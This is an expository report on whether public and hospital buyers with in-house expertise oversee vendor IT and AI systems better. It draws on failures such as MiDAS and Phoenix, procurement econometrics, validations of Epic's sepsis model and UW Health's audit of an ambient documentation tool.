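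Only six people enrolled on the first day. According to the GAO, the commitment for the core marketplace alone rose from $56 million to more than $209 million between September 2011 and February 2014. Two steps of the loop failed, because CMS tested too late to detect the faults in time and nobody clearly in charge acted on the warnings that did arrive. The inspector general's 2016 case study named the lack of clear leadership as the most critical failing, and linked it to the agency's inability to recognise how serious the problems had become.

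CMS then repaired the site in about two months. It put QSSI in charge of coordinating the contractors, and engineers from outside government joined the effort, with daily attention from the White House. Many of the original companies and officials stayed, so the recovery is some evidence that technical staff and a clear decision-maker can rescue a failing project. However, the team also had money, political backing and a fault visible to the whole country.

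### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency is the closest of the four to the benefits agency imagined earlier. In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which FAST Enterprises had built for about $47 million. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records, flagged mismatches and could issue a fraud finding without any staff member looking at the case. According to press accounts, the agency shed about a third of its workforce around the time of the launch.

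Claimants who later sued described two features of MiDAS that made false fraud findings likely. The system spread a person's reported earnings evenly over a quarter. If someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, the system treated this as $500 a week for all 13 weeks, so an honest claimant appeared to have worked while drawing benefits. MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and treated no reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, on top of repayment, and the state collected it by taking wages and tax refunds.

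Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, reports the state's own later review. MiDAS had made 40,195 fraud findings by itself, and 85% of them were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 findings, of which 44% were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the difference in error rates does not measure how much the staff helped. The agency stopped the fully automatic findings in 2015, after claimants had gone to federal court. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a separate lawsuit.

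The agency failed to detect the errors, though doing so would have taken very little expertise. At an error rate of 85%, a random sample of ten fraud findings would almost certainly have included at least five wrong ones. A caseworker who knew the rules could have checked the sample in a day or two during the first month. The vendor could not have done this as easily, because judging a finding requires knowing Michigan's benefit rules and how people lose their jobs. The state was also responsible for letting software issue fraud accusations without human review, a decision that is hard to attribute to a shortage of programmers.

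### Five British programmes

*Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, covers five British programmes in which the government's way of buying contributed to the difficulties. According to the report, the programmes were delayed by a combined total of at least 29 years and cost more than £3 billion extra, 26% above the original forecasts.

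| Programme | Purpose | Added cost (£ million) | Added cost (%) | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Services Mobile Communications | New communications network for police, fire and ambulance services | 1,788 | 19 | 7 |
| Universal Credit | Single welfare payment | 912 | 45 | 6 |
| National Law Enforcement Data | Replacement for the Police National Computer | 457 | 68 | 5 |
| Digital Services at the Border | New border systems | 112 | 56 | 3 |
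| Electronic monitoring | Tagging of offenders | 23 | 18 | 8 |

The 29-year total is the sum of five delays that partly overlapped. The costs come from audits of different dates and mix several price bases. For Universal Credit, the original estimate is in 2017–18 prices and the latest is in 2022–23 prices, and the auditors named inflation as one of the two main reasons for the increase. The figure for the emergency network, by contrast, understates the increase because it starts from a 2019 forecast and leaves out earlier rises. The auditors also do not estimate how much of these costs buyers would have saved if they had been better informed.

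Few people in government combined knowledge of technology with knowledge of contracts. The Government Commercial Function, the network of civil servants who buy for government, had around 6,000 members. Fifteen of them managed relations with the 19 largest digital suppliers. The Crown Commercial Service, which sets up contracts that other public bodies can use, had 120 people with a digital focus. The Central Digital and Data Office, the government's centre of digital expertise, had four people working on digital procurement. The government spent at least £14 billion a year on digital technology but could not give a more exact figure.

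More than 28,000 people, about 5% of the civil service, worked in the government's digital and data profession, but commercial teams made most of the buying decisions, often without them. Several chief digital and information officers, who run departments' technology, told the auditors that colleagues could exclude them from advising on purchases, or called them in only after approving the business case or signing the contract. When specialists asked for features needed to keep a system sound and maintainable, commercial teams sometimes cut them as "savings". Some commercial teams would not let specialists talk to suppliers before the tender because they feared breaking procurement rules.

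The auditors conclude that government struggles to act as an "intelligent client". The more common term, also used by nuclear regulators, is *intelligent customer*. It means a buyer that knows enough to specify what it needs, supervise the supplier and judge the result. The auditors say a department cannot manage a digital contract unless it understands the technology, the product's life cycle and the commercial strategies of the companies behind it. It therefore needs technical staff at the regular meetings held after the contract is signed, when many departments turn their attention elsewhere.

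Much of this evidence comes from digital leaders describing their own exclusion, and they have an interest in a larger role. Senior officials gave a milder account at a hearing of the Public Accounts Committee, the committee of MPs that examines government spending (*Oral evidence*, 2025). Andrew Forzani, the government's chief commercial officer, had spent the previous seven years in defence. Asked whether purchasing was too commercially led, he said, "I have not really seen that." Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, called the record on bringing the professions together early "quite mixed", with some departments better than others.

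The MPs agreed with the auditors. Markson (2025), in *Government 'lacks capability' to address longstanding digital procurement issues*, reports that the MPs concluded major programmes had often failed because government struggled to act as an "intelligent customer". They called having 15 specialists among 6,000 staff "simply not tenable" and doubted that a planned centre of excellence with 24 experts could make up the shortfall. They also found it unclear who was ultimately responsible for improvement. Computer Weekly's *Whitehall fails to recognise digital procurement challenge, says PAC* adds that the committee wanted departments to say how they would change the ratio of digital commercial experts to other commercial staff.

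A year later that ratio was still unknown. In May 2026 the Cabinet Office and the science department told the committee that they considered six of its recommendations closed. The committee replied on 4 June that it was "not yet reassured", according to Beyond the Vote's summary, *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026). The MPs could find no single plan setting out which skills the government needed, which it had and which were missing.

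### Missing knowledge and overruled knowledge

These cases support different remedies, depending on whether the buyer lacked knowledge or had it and did not use it. MiDAS comes closest to a simple lack of knowledge. The agency had removed people from the decision and nobody systematically checked the results, though some of the remaining staff may well have noticed problems. CMS lacked the more technical ability to run a project in which many companies' work had to fit together, and it also did not act on warnings it had.

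Phoenix was mainly a case in which people who knew about the problems were overruled. Another payroll specialist at Miramichi would only have repeated concerns already raised by 14 departments and a consultancy. The Deputy Minister needed advice that did not pass through the executives whose schedule was at stake. Similarly, in much of what the National Audit Office describes, the specialists were already on staff but had no say in the contract. Horizon probably belongs in this group too, at least from 2010, although the later volumes may change our understanding of who had the power to stop the prosecutions.

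The two kinds of failure overlap, because it takes knowledge to recognise a warning. The Auditor General of Canada concluded that the Phoenix executives did not understand the importance of what they were told. In January 2016 project representatives admitted to other departments' leaders that Phoenix had more than 100 unresolved defects, but said that manual solutions were in place. The pay centre was already 23,000 files over its capacity, so a listener who knew payroll would have asked who would do the manual work. The government had potential absorptive capacity but little realised capacity, partly because the people with authority knew too little to understand the warnings.

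If the benefits agency's analyst can report only to the manager who promised savings from the system, the analyst needs another way to reach senior staff, or someone senior needs to know enough to ask the analyst directly.

### What a record of failures cannot prove

These projects were all documented because they went wrong. They can show how a lack of expertise did harm in a particular case, but working out how much expertise lowers the risk of failure would require comparing them with projects that went well.

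Inquiries that examine only failed projects cannot show whether weak in-house expertise makes failure more likely. Suppose that 20 out of 100 projects fail, and that inquiries find weak expertise in 16 of the 20. If 64 of the 80 successful buyers were just as weak, then 20% of both weak and strong buyers failed, and expertise made no difference. If only 16 of the successful buyers were weak, then half of the weak buyers failed, compared with about 6% of the strong ones. The inquiries would report the same findings in either case.

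Official ratings of current projects include the healthy ones, but they cannot show whether a buyer's expertise affected the outcome, because they are forecasts and do not record how much each buyer's staff knew. In 2022–23 the government judged that successful delivery appeared unachievable for 5 of its 31 major digital programmes (16%), compared with 23 of all 232 major programmes (10%). The difference amounts to about two programmes and could easily be chance.

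Warnings are similarly hard to weigh, because investigators search the files for them after a disaster and usually find some. Large projects probably attract gloomy memos whether or not they fail, and without the memos from successful projects, nobody can say how much weight a manager should give a colleague's alarm. Some of the evidence against Phoenix does not depend on hindsight, however, because the department had the failed test results and the count of 150 files per adviser before the launch.

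Investigators also tend to find the kind of cause they are trained to look for. Auditors examine management, so they report management failures. In a message accompanying the Phoenix audit, the Auditor General of Canada (2018) admitted that the audit showed how the project had failed but "cannot explain why the failure happened". Economists studying the same events might have put more weight on the promised savings, which gave everyone involved a reason to keep going.

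The bias can also make expertise look less useful than it is. When a competent buyer spots a fault in the supplier's first test and insists on a repair, there is no scandal and often no public document, whereas a failure can lead to a report several volumes long. To find out how much difference a buyer's knowledge makes, researchers need data on ordinary purchases, including the many that went well, and some measure of what the buyers knew.

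## Do buyers with more in-house expertise get better results?

Economists have records of thousands of government contracts, for purchases ranging from road repairs to winter boots, and can compare how well they went for buyers of differing competence. The studies described here are not about AI, but they test whether a capable buyer gets more out of a supplier.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

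If agencies with more in-house expertise have fewer late projects, their expertise may be the reason, but they may also have more money, easier projects or better managers, any of which could produce the same result. If they instead take on harder projects, the comparison could understate the benefit of expertise.

In the US federal government, harder work seems to reverse the ranking. Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, compared how employees rated their own units' work with how the agencies' contracts turned out. They scored each contract by dividing the planned cost or time by the actual figure. A contract planned for 100 days that took 125 scores 0.8, and one with no overrun scores 1. Here are the two agencies with the highest competence ratings and the two with the lowest:

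| Agency | Rated competence | Cost score | Time score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| NASA | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Department of Justice | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

In the table, the more competent agencies have worse contract outcomes. The researchers attribute this to those agencies buying more complex things, which tend to run late and over budget whoever manages them.

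### What happens when a key employee dies

Decarolis and colleagues studied 122,533 completed contracts for services or construction from 2010 to 2015. Each was worth more than $25,000 and was awarded competitively by one of 96 bureaus, the sub-units of federal agencies. On average, the contracts were due to take 244 days but took 486, and their cost rose from $532,000 to $892,000. About half had neither a delay nor a cost overrun.

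The competence ratings came from a yearly survey that asks federal employees to rate the overall quality of their unit's work on a five-step scale from very poor to very good. The researchers averaged the answers for each bureau. Many respondents had nothing to do with purchasing, so the ratings aren't just a measure of how the contracts went, but they also describe the whole bureau rather than its buyers' technical knowledge.

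The researchers first compared contracts of similar type, size and planned length within the same agency. Bureaus that were one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) more competent did only 0.05 standard deviations better on cost and 0.03 on time. But contracts of the same type and size can still differ in difficulty in ways nobody recorded.

They therefore looked for an *instrument*, something that changes a bureau's competence but is unrelated to how difficult its contracts are. They used two, both based on deaths among white-collar staff. The first was whether at least one bureau employee who was under 50 and earned $50,000 or more had died in a given year. The second was whether a member of the bureau's staff had died in the year of the award in the state where the contractor was to do the work. The researchers reasoned that an unexpected death disrupts a badly run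 office more than a well-run one.

Where a member of staff had died nearby, the bureau's competence rating was 0.14 standard deviations lower and the contract's cost score was 0.06 lower. If deaths harm contracts only by making the bureau less competent, the effect of competence on the cost score is the second number divided by the first, about 0.43 (0.47 using unrounded figures). Using both instruments together gives estimates of 0.37 for cost and 0.36 for time, many times larger than in the simple comparison.

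An increase of one standard deviation in a bureau's competence reduces delays by 23%, cost overruns by 29% and the number of renegotiations by about half. The researchers calculate that raising every bureau to the level of a NASA research centre near the top of the range would have saved $14.7 billion across the sample, equal to a third of all the overruns.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that deaths affect contracts only through competence. But a death can also delay a contract simply because the dead person was running it. The researchers reply that their survey question is broad enough to capture every such effect. If so, "competence" includes having enough staff and being able to replace them, and the result is weak evidence about technical knowledge in particular.

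Bureau size may also bias the results, because a bureau with more staff is more likely to lose an employee. About 91% of the contracts came from bureaus that had lost a younger, well-paid employee that year, so the first instrument relies on comparing them with the other 9%. The main estimates adjust for how much a bureau buys but apparently not for how many people it employs. When the researchers compared each bureau with itself over time, the effects were not statistically significant. They attribute this to ratings that barely changed in six years, and a version based on longer-run changes agreed with the main result. The direction of the effect seems believable, but the estimate of its exact size is not very reliable.

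They also looked at which factors were associated with a high competence rating. Answers on whether colleagues "cooperate to get the job done" accounted for 83% of the variation in ratings between bureaus, and answers on whether the unit could recruit people with the right skills accounted for 40%. Once the researchers controlled for cooperation, skills had no association with cost performance and only a small one with time. These are correlations, and the skills question is more about recruitment than what existing staff know. Still, the results are consistent with what happened at Phoenix, where several people knew about the problems but the official who could have stopped the launch was unaware of them.

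### Following buyers from job to job

*Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) used a different method to separate the effect of buyers from that of their circumstances. It analysed 16 million purchases of off-the-shelf goods that Russian public bodies made through electronic auctions between 2011 and 2016. The researchers used the wording of the contracts to sort the goods into narrow categories, so they could treat a lower price within a category as a better result.

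Russian procurement officers often change employers or buy for several organisations at once. If a hospital starts paying less when a new officer arrives, and that officer also got low prices elsewhere, the officer is probably the reason. When organisations switched from an officer in the worst-performing quarter of officers to one in the best, prices fell by 18% on average. They fell at the time of the switch, with no sign that they were already falling, and switches in the other direction raised prices by a similar amount.

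Best and colleagues conclude that officers and their organisations explain 39% of the variation in prices, about half each. That figure compares standard deviations (roughly 0.49 against 1.28). The share is about 15% if measured by variance, which is more usual. Even so, they estimate that raising the weakest quarter of officers and organisations to the standard of the best quarter would save about $10 billion a year, out of $86 billion.

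The buyers who paid less also tended to have fewer problems such as delays, overruns and complaints, so they did not get their lower prices by accepting worse service. They were more experienced, specialised more in particular products, and attracted and admitted more bidders. In one case, an officer buying winter boots for an orphanage in Saratov rejected a supplier whose application left out the height of the sole and heel. Only two bids remained, and the orphanage paid close to the maximum price. An officer who knew more about boots might have judged that the missing measurement did not matter.

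### Engineers and consultants

Road building is closer to a deployer's situation, because the buyer needs technical staff to supervise a technical supplier. American state transport departments usually plan road work, hire contractors to do it and inspect the results. Liscow, Slattery and Nober (2025), in *State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs*, linked about 1,700 projects in California to the state engineers who ran them. They measured an engineer's quality by pay above what job title and year would predict, which partly reflects experience.

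Projects cost 14% less when the engineer in overall charge was at the 75th percentile of quality rather than the 25th, a saving of $384,000 on the median project. A better construction supervisor reduced overruns but did not by itself change the total cost. Liscow and colleagues explain that decisions made during planning and bidding limit what the supervisor can do. Decarolis and colleagues found that staff deaths did more damage while a bureau was designing the tender than after it had signed the contract. The benefits agency would probably also gain most from its experts before signing, while it can still insist on access to logs and notice of changes.

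In years when an extra 1% of a district's engineers retired, its average project cost 4.3% more and took 12 days longer. The median cost rose less, and that rise could be due to chance. The researchers estimate that an overall project head one standard deviation better than average saves $749,000 a year, or $475,000 on a more cautious assumption. The average project head costs $154,000 in pay and benefits.

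States that rely more on consultants seem to pay more for road resurfacing. Liscow, Nober and Slattery (2024), in *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs*, surveyed officials and contractors across the country and collected data on resurfacing costs. A one standard deviation rise in reported consultant costs was associated with almost 20% higher costs per lane-mile, and a similar rise in transport staff per resident with 16% lower costs. According to the people surveyed, consultants often draw up plans that lack detail, so contractors bid higher to cover the risk and renegotiate when the work changes. Liscow and colleagues stress that these are only correlations. A state that cannot fill its engineering jobs might hire consultants and also pay more for other reasons.

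Research on management advice in English hospitals has found a similar pattern. Kirkpatrick and four co-authors followed National Health Service (NHS) hospital trusts for four years and found that those spending more on management consultants were less efficient. Discover Society's *The inefficiency of using management consultants in public sector organisations* (2018) puts the average loss, on top of the fees, at £10,600 a year per trust, which is tiny for a hospital. It adds that a third of the heaviest spenders improved modestly. The University of Bristol's *Management consultancy and inefficiency in the NHS* reports no significant effect on patient experience scores.

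PolicyBristol's *A consultancy habit?*, which summarises later research on 120 trusts, reports that past spending on consultants strongly predicted further spending, even where performance had not improved. One possible explanation, based on Cohen and Levinthal's theory, is that a trust with little knowledge of its own cannot tell whether advice has worked. But struggling trusts may simply hire more consultants, and management advice is a different service from software testing.

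### When oversight makes things worse

More oversight does not always help. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Oversight of cost overruns does not always help* (2019) quotes a study by Calvo, Cui and Serpa of a federal rule under which procurement officers actively oversee a contractor's operations if the project's budget is above a cut-off, and waive most checks if it is below. Projects just above and just below the cut-off should otherwise be much alike, so the rule works as a rough experiment. Oversight increased delays by 6.1% to 13.8% and cost overruns by 1.4% to 1.6%. It did the most harm in several situations, including when the contractor was new to public projects, and sometimes helped when the contractor was experienced.

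The result is compatible with the other studies because Calvo, Cui and Serpa compared more checking with less, regardless of the checkers' ability. An agency that orders untrained staff to inspect its AI vendor every week could slow the project and learn very little.

### From roads and boots to AI

These results are most likely to apply to AI at the purchase stage. Decarolis and colleagues included IT and telecommunications services in their sample, although their main estimates pool these with construction, medical services and many other categories. They found that competence mattered more in bureaus that awarded more complex contracts, and where the procedure gave the buyer more discretion. Buying an AI system is complex and leaves much to the buyer's judgement, so the benefits agency might gain more from competence than the average bureau did.

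The evidence is much weaker for the period after the purchase. These researchers mostly measured prices, delays and overruns, and did not test whether a buyer noticed a fault in a running system. If the agency's vendor delivered the scoring system on the agreed day at the agreed price, the purchase would score a perfect 1 for both cost and time, even if the system then sent honest claimants to the investigators for years.

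Good oversight can even look like failure on these measures. Suppose the agency's analyst finds before launch that the system misreads seasonal earnings, and the agency refuses to go live until the vendor has fixed it. The contract is now delayed and may have to be renegotiated. The executives in charge of Phoenix did the opposite when they cut functions to hold down the cost. The studies may therefore understate the value of a competent overseer. Keeping a project on schedule and catching its faults may also be different skills, so a bureau could be good at one and poor at the other.

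Experience may also build up more slowly with AI. A procurement officer sees the price as soon as an auction ends, and a road engineer can inspect the finished surface. The benefits agency gets no such feedback on routine claims unless staff check a sample. Knowledge of a model's weaknesses may also go out of date at the next update, while an engineer's knowledge of asphalt lasts for years.

The agency cannot use any of these estimates to calculate how many staff it needs. A standard deviation of competence measures how a bureau compares with others, and the survey data behind it do not include how many analysts each bureau had. The California researchers could compare an engineer's pay with the money that engineer saved because both appeared in the state's accounts. To do the same for an AI analyst, the agency would have to put a value on the faults the analyst catches, but most of the cost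 of a missed fault falls on claimants and does not appear in the agency's accounts.

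## What do hospitals find when they test vendors' AI themselves?

US hospitals offer the best direct evidence on whether a capable buyer notices faults in a system already in use. Thousands of them use AI, and many run the same vendor's product, so researchers can compare how it performs in different places. Hospital records also show, within days or weeks, which patients had the illness a system was meant to predict. Since 2023, the American Hospital Association has included questions about predictive AI in its national survey of hospital information technology. In the first two rounds with these questions, it also asked whether hospitals test the AI.

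### A test of Epic's sepsis warning

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the condition is hard to recognise while it develops. More than half of American hospitals use electronic health records from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

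Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them, or 7%.

Their main measure was the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The sepsis model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI).

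The AUC describes how well a model ranks patients, whatever score the hospital chooses as the trigger for an alert. *Sensitivity*, the share of real cases that trigger an alert, depends on that choice. Michigan's researchers counted an alert at a score of 6 or more, which was within Epic's recommended range. Their published totals give this breakdown:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
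| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations, and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis.

Even these figures overstate the model's usefulness, because clinicians had already recognised many of the patients it flagged. Only 183 of the 843 sepsis patients it flagged had not received timely antibiotics. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* adds that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed received timely antibiotics anyway, which leaves about 680 who did not. Roughly 870 patients could therefore have benefited from a warning, and the model flagged about a fifth of them. Clinicians would have had to look at 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

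### What the test required

For all of this, Michigan needed the scores that Epic's model had already produced, the patients' records and someone who could link the two, but not Epic's code or training data. The calculations are standard statistics.

Deciding which patients had sepsis, and from what moment, was harder. Epic had used billing codes to identify cases, and had treated sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, a doctor and one of the study's leaders, objected to both choices. Hospitals bill in different ways, so the codes are unreliable. And a model trained on Epic's start time learns to predict which cases clinicians will notice and when, but hospitals want help with the cases clinicians overlook. Michigan used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and left out alerts that came after a clinician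 had acted.

Singh attributed the gap between the results to these differences, and said that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms. A statistician who knew nothing about sepsis could have repeated Epic's method at Michigan and perhaps confirmed its figures. It took subject-matter expertise to see that Epic had measured something of little use to a hospital.

The study had twelve authors, including doctors, nurses and an engineer. The number of authors doesn't show how many hours the work took, and a hospital deciding only whether to keep its alerts on could probably manage with fewer people than a journal article requires. But somebody also has to think of testing the model. Healthcare Innovation, citing *Wired*, reports that Singh became curious after the university's health system asked him to chair a committee on its uses of machine learning. The hospital already had a licence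 for Epic's model, and nobody independent had checked how well it worked.

Michigan's nurses had meanwhile noticed a problem without any statistics. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses reported too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* offers two possible explanations. The model may have become less accurate because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients, or the alerts may have been accurate but the hospital had more very sick patients than its staff could respond to. Someone needed data from many patients to work out which explanation was right.

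### Epic's reply, and its second version

Epic disputed the study. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to catch as many possible cases as it can. It said a higher threshold would suit ordinary doctors and nurses because it would produce fewer false alarms. Epic also said that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that the model could have helped the 183 patients who were treated late.

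Epic was right that a higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than the 67% of cases it missed at a score of 6. No threshold would have changed the AUC. The company's argument about tuning is stronger, but it implies that a hospital cannot simply switch the product on and needs someone who can balance missed cases against false alarms for each group of staff.

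Michigan's result does not show how well the first version worked elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, so some hospitals may have got the performance Epic promised. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once.

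Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, answers some of the earlier criticisms of method, and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. To compare them fairly, they found the score at which each system would catch 60% of its sepsis cases:

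| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version performed better than the first at every site, where the first had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. These figures use a different definition of sepsis, so Michigan's 0.82 is not directly comparable with its earlier 0.63. This time the vendor's own range, 0.83 to 0.86, was close to the hospitals' results.

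Hospitals still had to test locally because the right threshold varied so much between them. With Emory's score of 37, Michigan would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases, and with Michigan's 14, Emory's staff would have faced many more false alarms. Epic cannot supply one correct threshold for every hospital, because it depends on each hospital's patients and on how many alerts its staff can handle.

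The researchers also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour when no blood count was available, since the model is unreliable without one. This excluded 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. A hospital that read only the AUC would not learn that the model produces no reliable score for these patients before their sepsis begins.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Some of those still using the first may have tested it and found that it suited their patients, while others may never have checked.

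### How many hospitals test their models?

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues analysed the answers that 2,425 hospitals gave the American Hospital Association in 2023. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy and 44% for bias (working less well for some groups of patients than for others). According to Healthcare Dive, these figures refer to tests on a hospital's or health system's own data, known as *local evaluation*.

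The survey asked hospitals what share of their models they had tested, and offered the answers all, most, some, few, none and don't know. Nong's percentages nearly match the shares of hospitals that answered "all" or "most" in 2023, which were 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias. Including hospitals that had tested only some or a few models raises the shares to 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias.

In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records, and their answers on testing were as follows:

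| Type of check | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Thorough testing had become more common. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, found similar increases in the same surveys. But the share of hospitals that had tested at least one model barely changed, so the growth came mainly from hospitals that already did some testing.

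Very few hospitals said they tested nothing. Many more did not know, although the survey is meant to be completed by the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, usually the chief information officer. If that person can't say whether anyone has checked the models for bias, any results are unlikely to be influencing decisions. Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had built their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. These hospitals would not know whom to contact if a model failed, though such a large rise in one year may partly reflect who filled in the form.

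Hospitals were more likely to test their models if they were richer, belonged to a larger health system or had built the models themselves. In 2024, 76% of system members had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. A system may run one test on behalf of all its hospitals, so a small member that reports testing may not have analysts of its own. The possible reasons Nong and her colleagues gave for not testing include cost, a lack of technical capacity and a belief that nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

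Hospitals reported all these figures themselves. A hospital could answer yes after a study like Michigan's or after a glance at the vendor's dashboard, and the question did not cover what the tests found or whether anyone acted on them. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. Huang and colleagues found that non-respondents were more often small, rural and independent. Statistical weighting corrects for such differences, but not for ones that nobody recorded. The link between building models and testing them is only an association. Skilled staff may make a hospital better at both, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory would predict, or a rich hospital may be able to afford both.

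### From building to buying

That link matters more now because hospitals are adopting generative AI, which writes text, and they build less of it themselves. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed 2,203 hospitals' answers to the 2025 survey and found that 77% used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI. The share with generative AI built into the electronic record rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The most common use, at about 73% of hospitals, was *ambient documentation*, in which software listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note.

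Hospitals could name more than one source for their tools:

| Source of tools | Hospitals using predictive AI | Hospitals using generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor of the electronic record | 74% | 61% |
| Another outside developer | 68% | 85% |
| The hospital itself | 55% | 29% |

Even the 29% probably overstates how many hospitals build their own generative AI models. Richwine and colleagues think that "self-developed" mostly means adapting a commercial model, for example by writing instructions for it. Staff who write and test such instructions still learn where the model goes wrong, but they learn less about how it works than staff who have trained a model on the hospital's own records.

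A hospital that builds models already has people with much of the skill needed to test vendors' AI, while one that buys everything would have to hire and keep testers for that purpose. Membership of a health system was again a strong predictor of whether a hospital built its own tools. After allowing for size, ownership and other characteristics, members were 43 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to build predictive tools and 23 points more likely to build generative ones.

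Generative AI also has to be tested differently. The sepsis model produces a number, which a hospital can compare with what happened to the patient. A clinic note has no single correct version, so the hospital first has to decide which features of the note to check. Richwine and colleagues report how many hospitals use generative AI and where they get it, but not how many test it.

### How UW Health found and fixed a fault

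UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital system, checked a generative tool closely. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) describes how UW Health's researchers introduced ambient documentation software from the company Abridge. From June to October 2024, 20 clinicians tried it while the hospital prepared a larger trial.

Before UW Health introduced the AI, its standard note template automatically listed every diagnosis the clinician had entered during the visit. The list reminded clinicians to support each one in the note. UW Health removed it when it introduced the AI, to simplify the template and make use of the assessment the software drafted. Staff then reviewed 797 visits by hand and found that the accuracy of diagnosis coding had dropped from 79% to 35%. Some diagnoses in the note were missing from the official list for the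 visit, some on the list had no support in the note, and some codes were not specific enough. Insurers can refuse to pay when the codes and the note don't match.

UW Health put an automatic list of diagnoses back into the template and retrained its clinicians. It then measured accuracy again and found it was 80%. By then it had completed all five steps of the oversight loop.

The fault came from how the hospital had integrated Abridge's product with its own records, not from any deterioration in the model, so Abridge could not have found it by testing the model alone. A vendor that examined the hospital's finished notes might have noticed the fault, but it would have needed access to them and some knowledge of the hospital's coding. For a similar reason, aircraft engine makers employ engineers who understand the parts they buy.

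The hospital's automatic monitoring did not clearly detect the fault either; people found it by reading the notes. Every two weeks, a statistical system checked for changes in how long clinicians spent on notes, how much they worked outside normal hours and how often they used the AI. Around the time of the template problem, time spent on notes rose by an average of 0.43 hours per eight-hour day. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a fall of 0.05 hours to a rise of 0.91, so chance could explain the increase. The other two changes were even less certain. The system had little data because it covered only 20 clinicians, and none of its three measures tracks whether a diagnosis is correct.

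Professional coders, who specialise in matching diagnoses to codes, spent 598 hours on that reading, about fifteen working weeks for one person. The hospital could not keep this up for the 66 clinicians in its full trial, so it built an automatic checker with OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the ten most common diagnoses, 88% of the codes the checker assigned were right by the professional coders' standard, but it found only 66% of the codes it should have. Its overall scores for how well notes complied with the rules tracked the coders' scores closely (correlation 0.97). So the hospital could use the checker to spot a general decline, but not to confirm that an individual note complied. The hospital knew the checker's weaknesses only because the coders had done the same work by hand.

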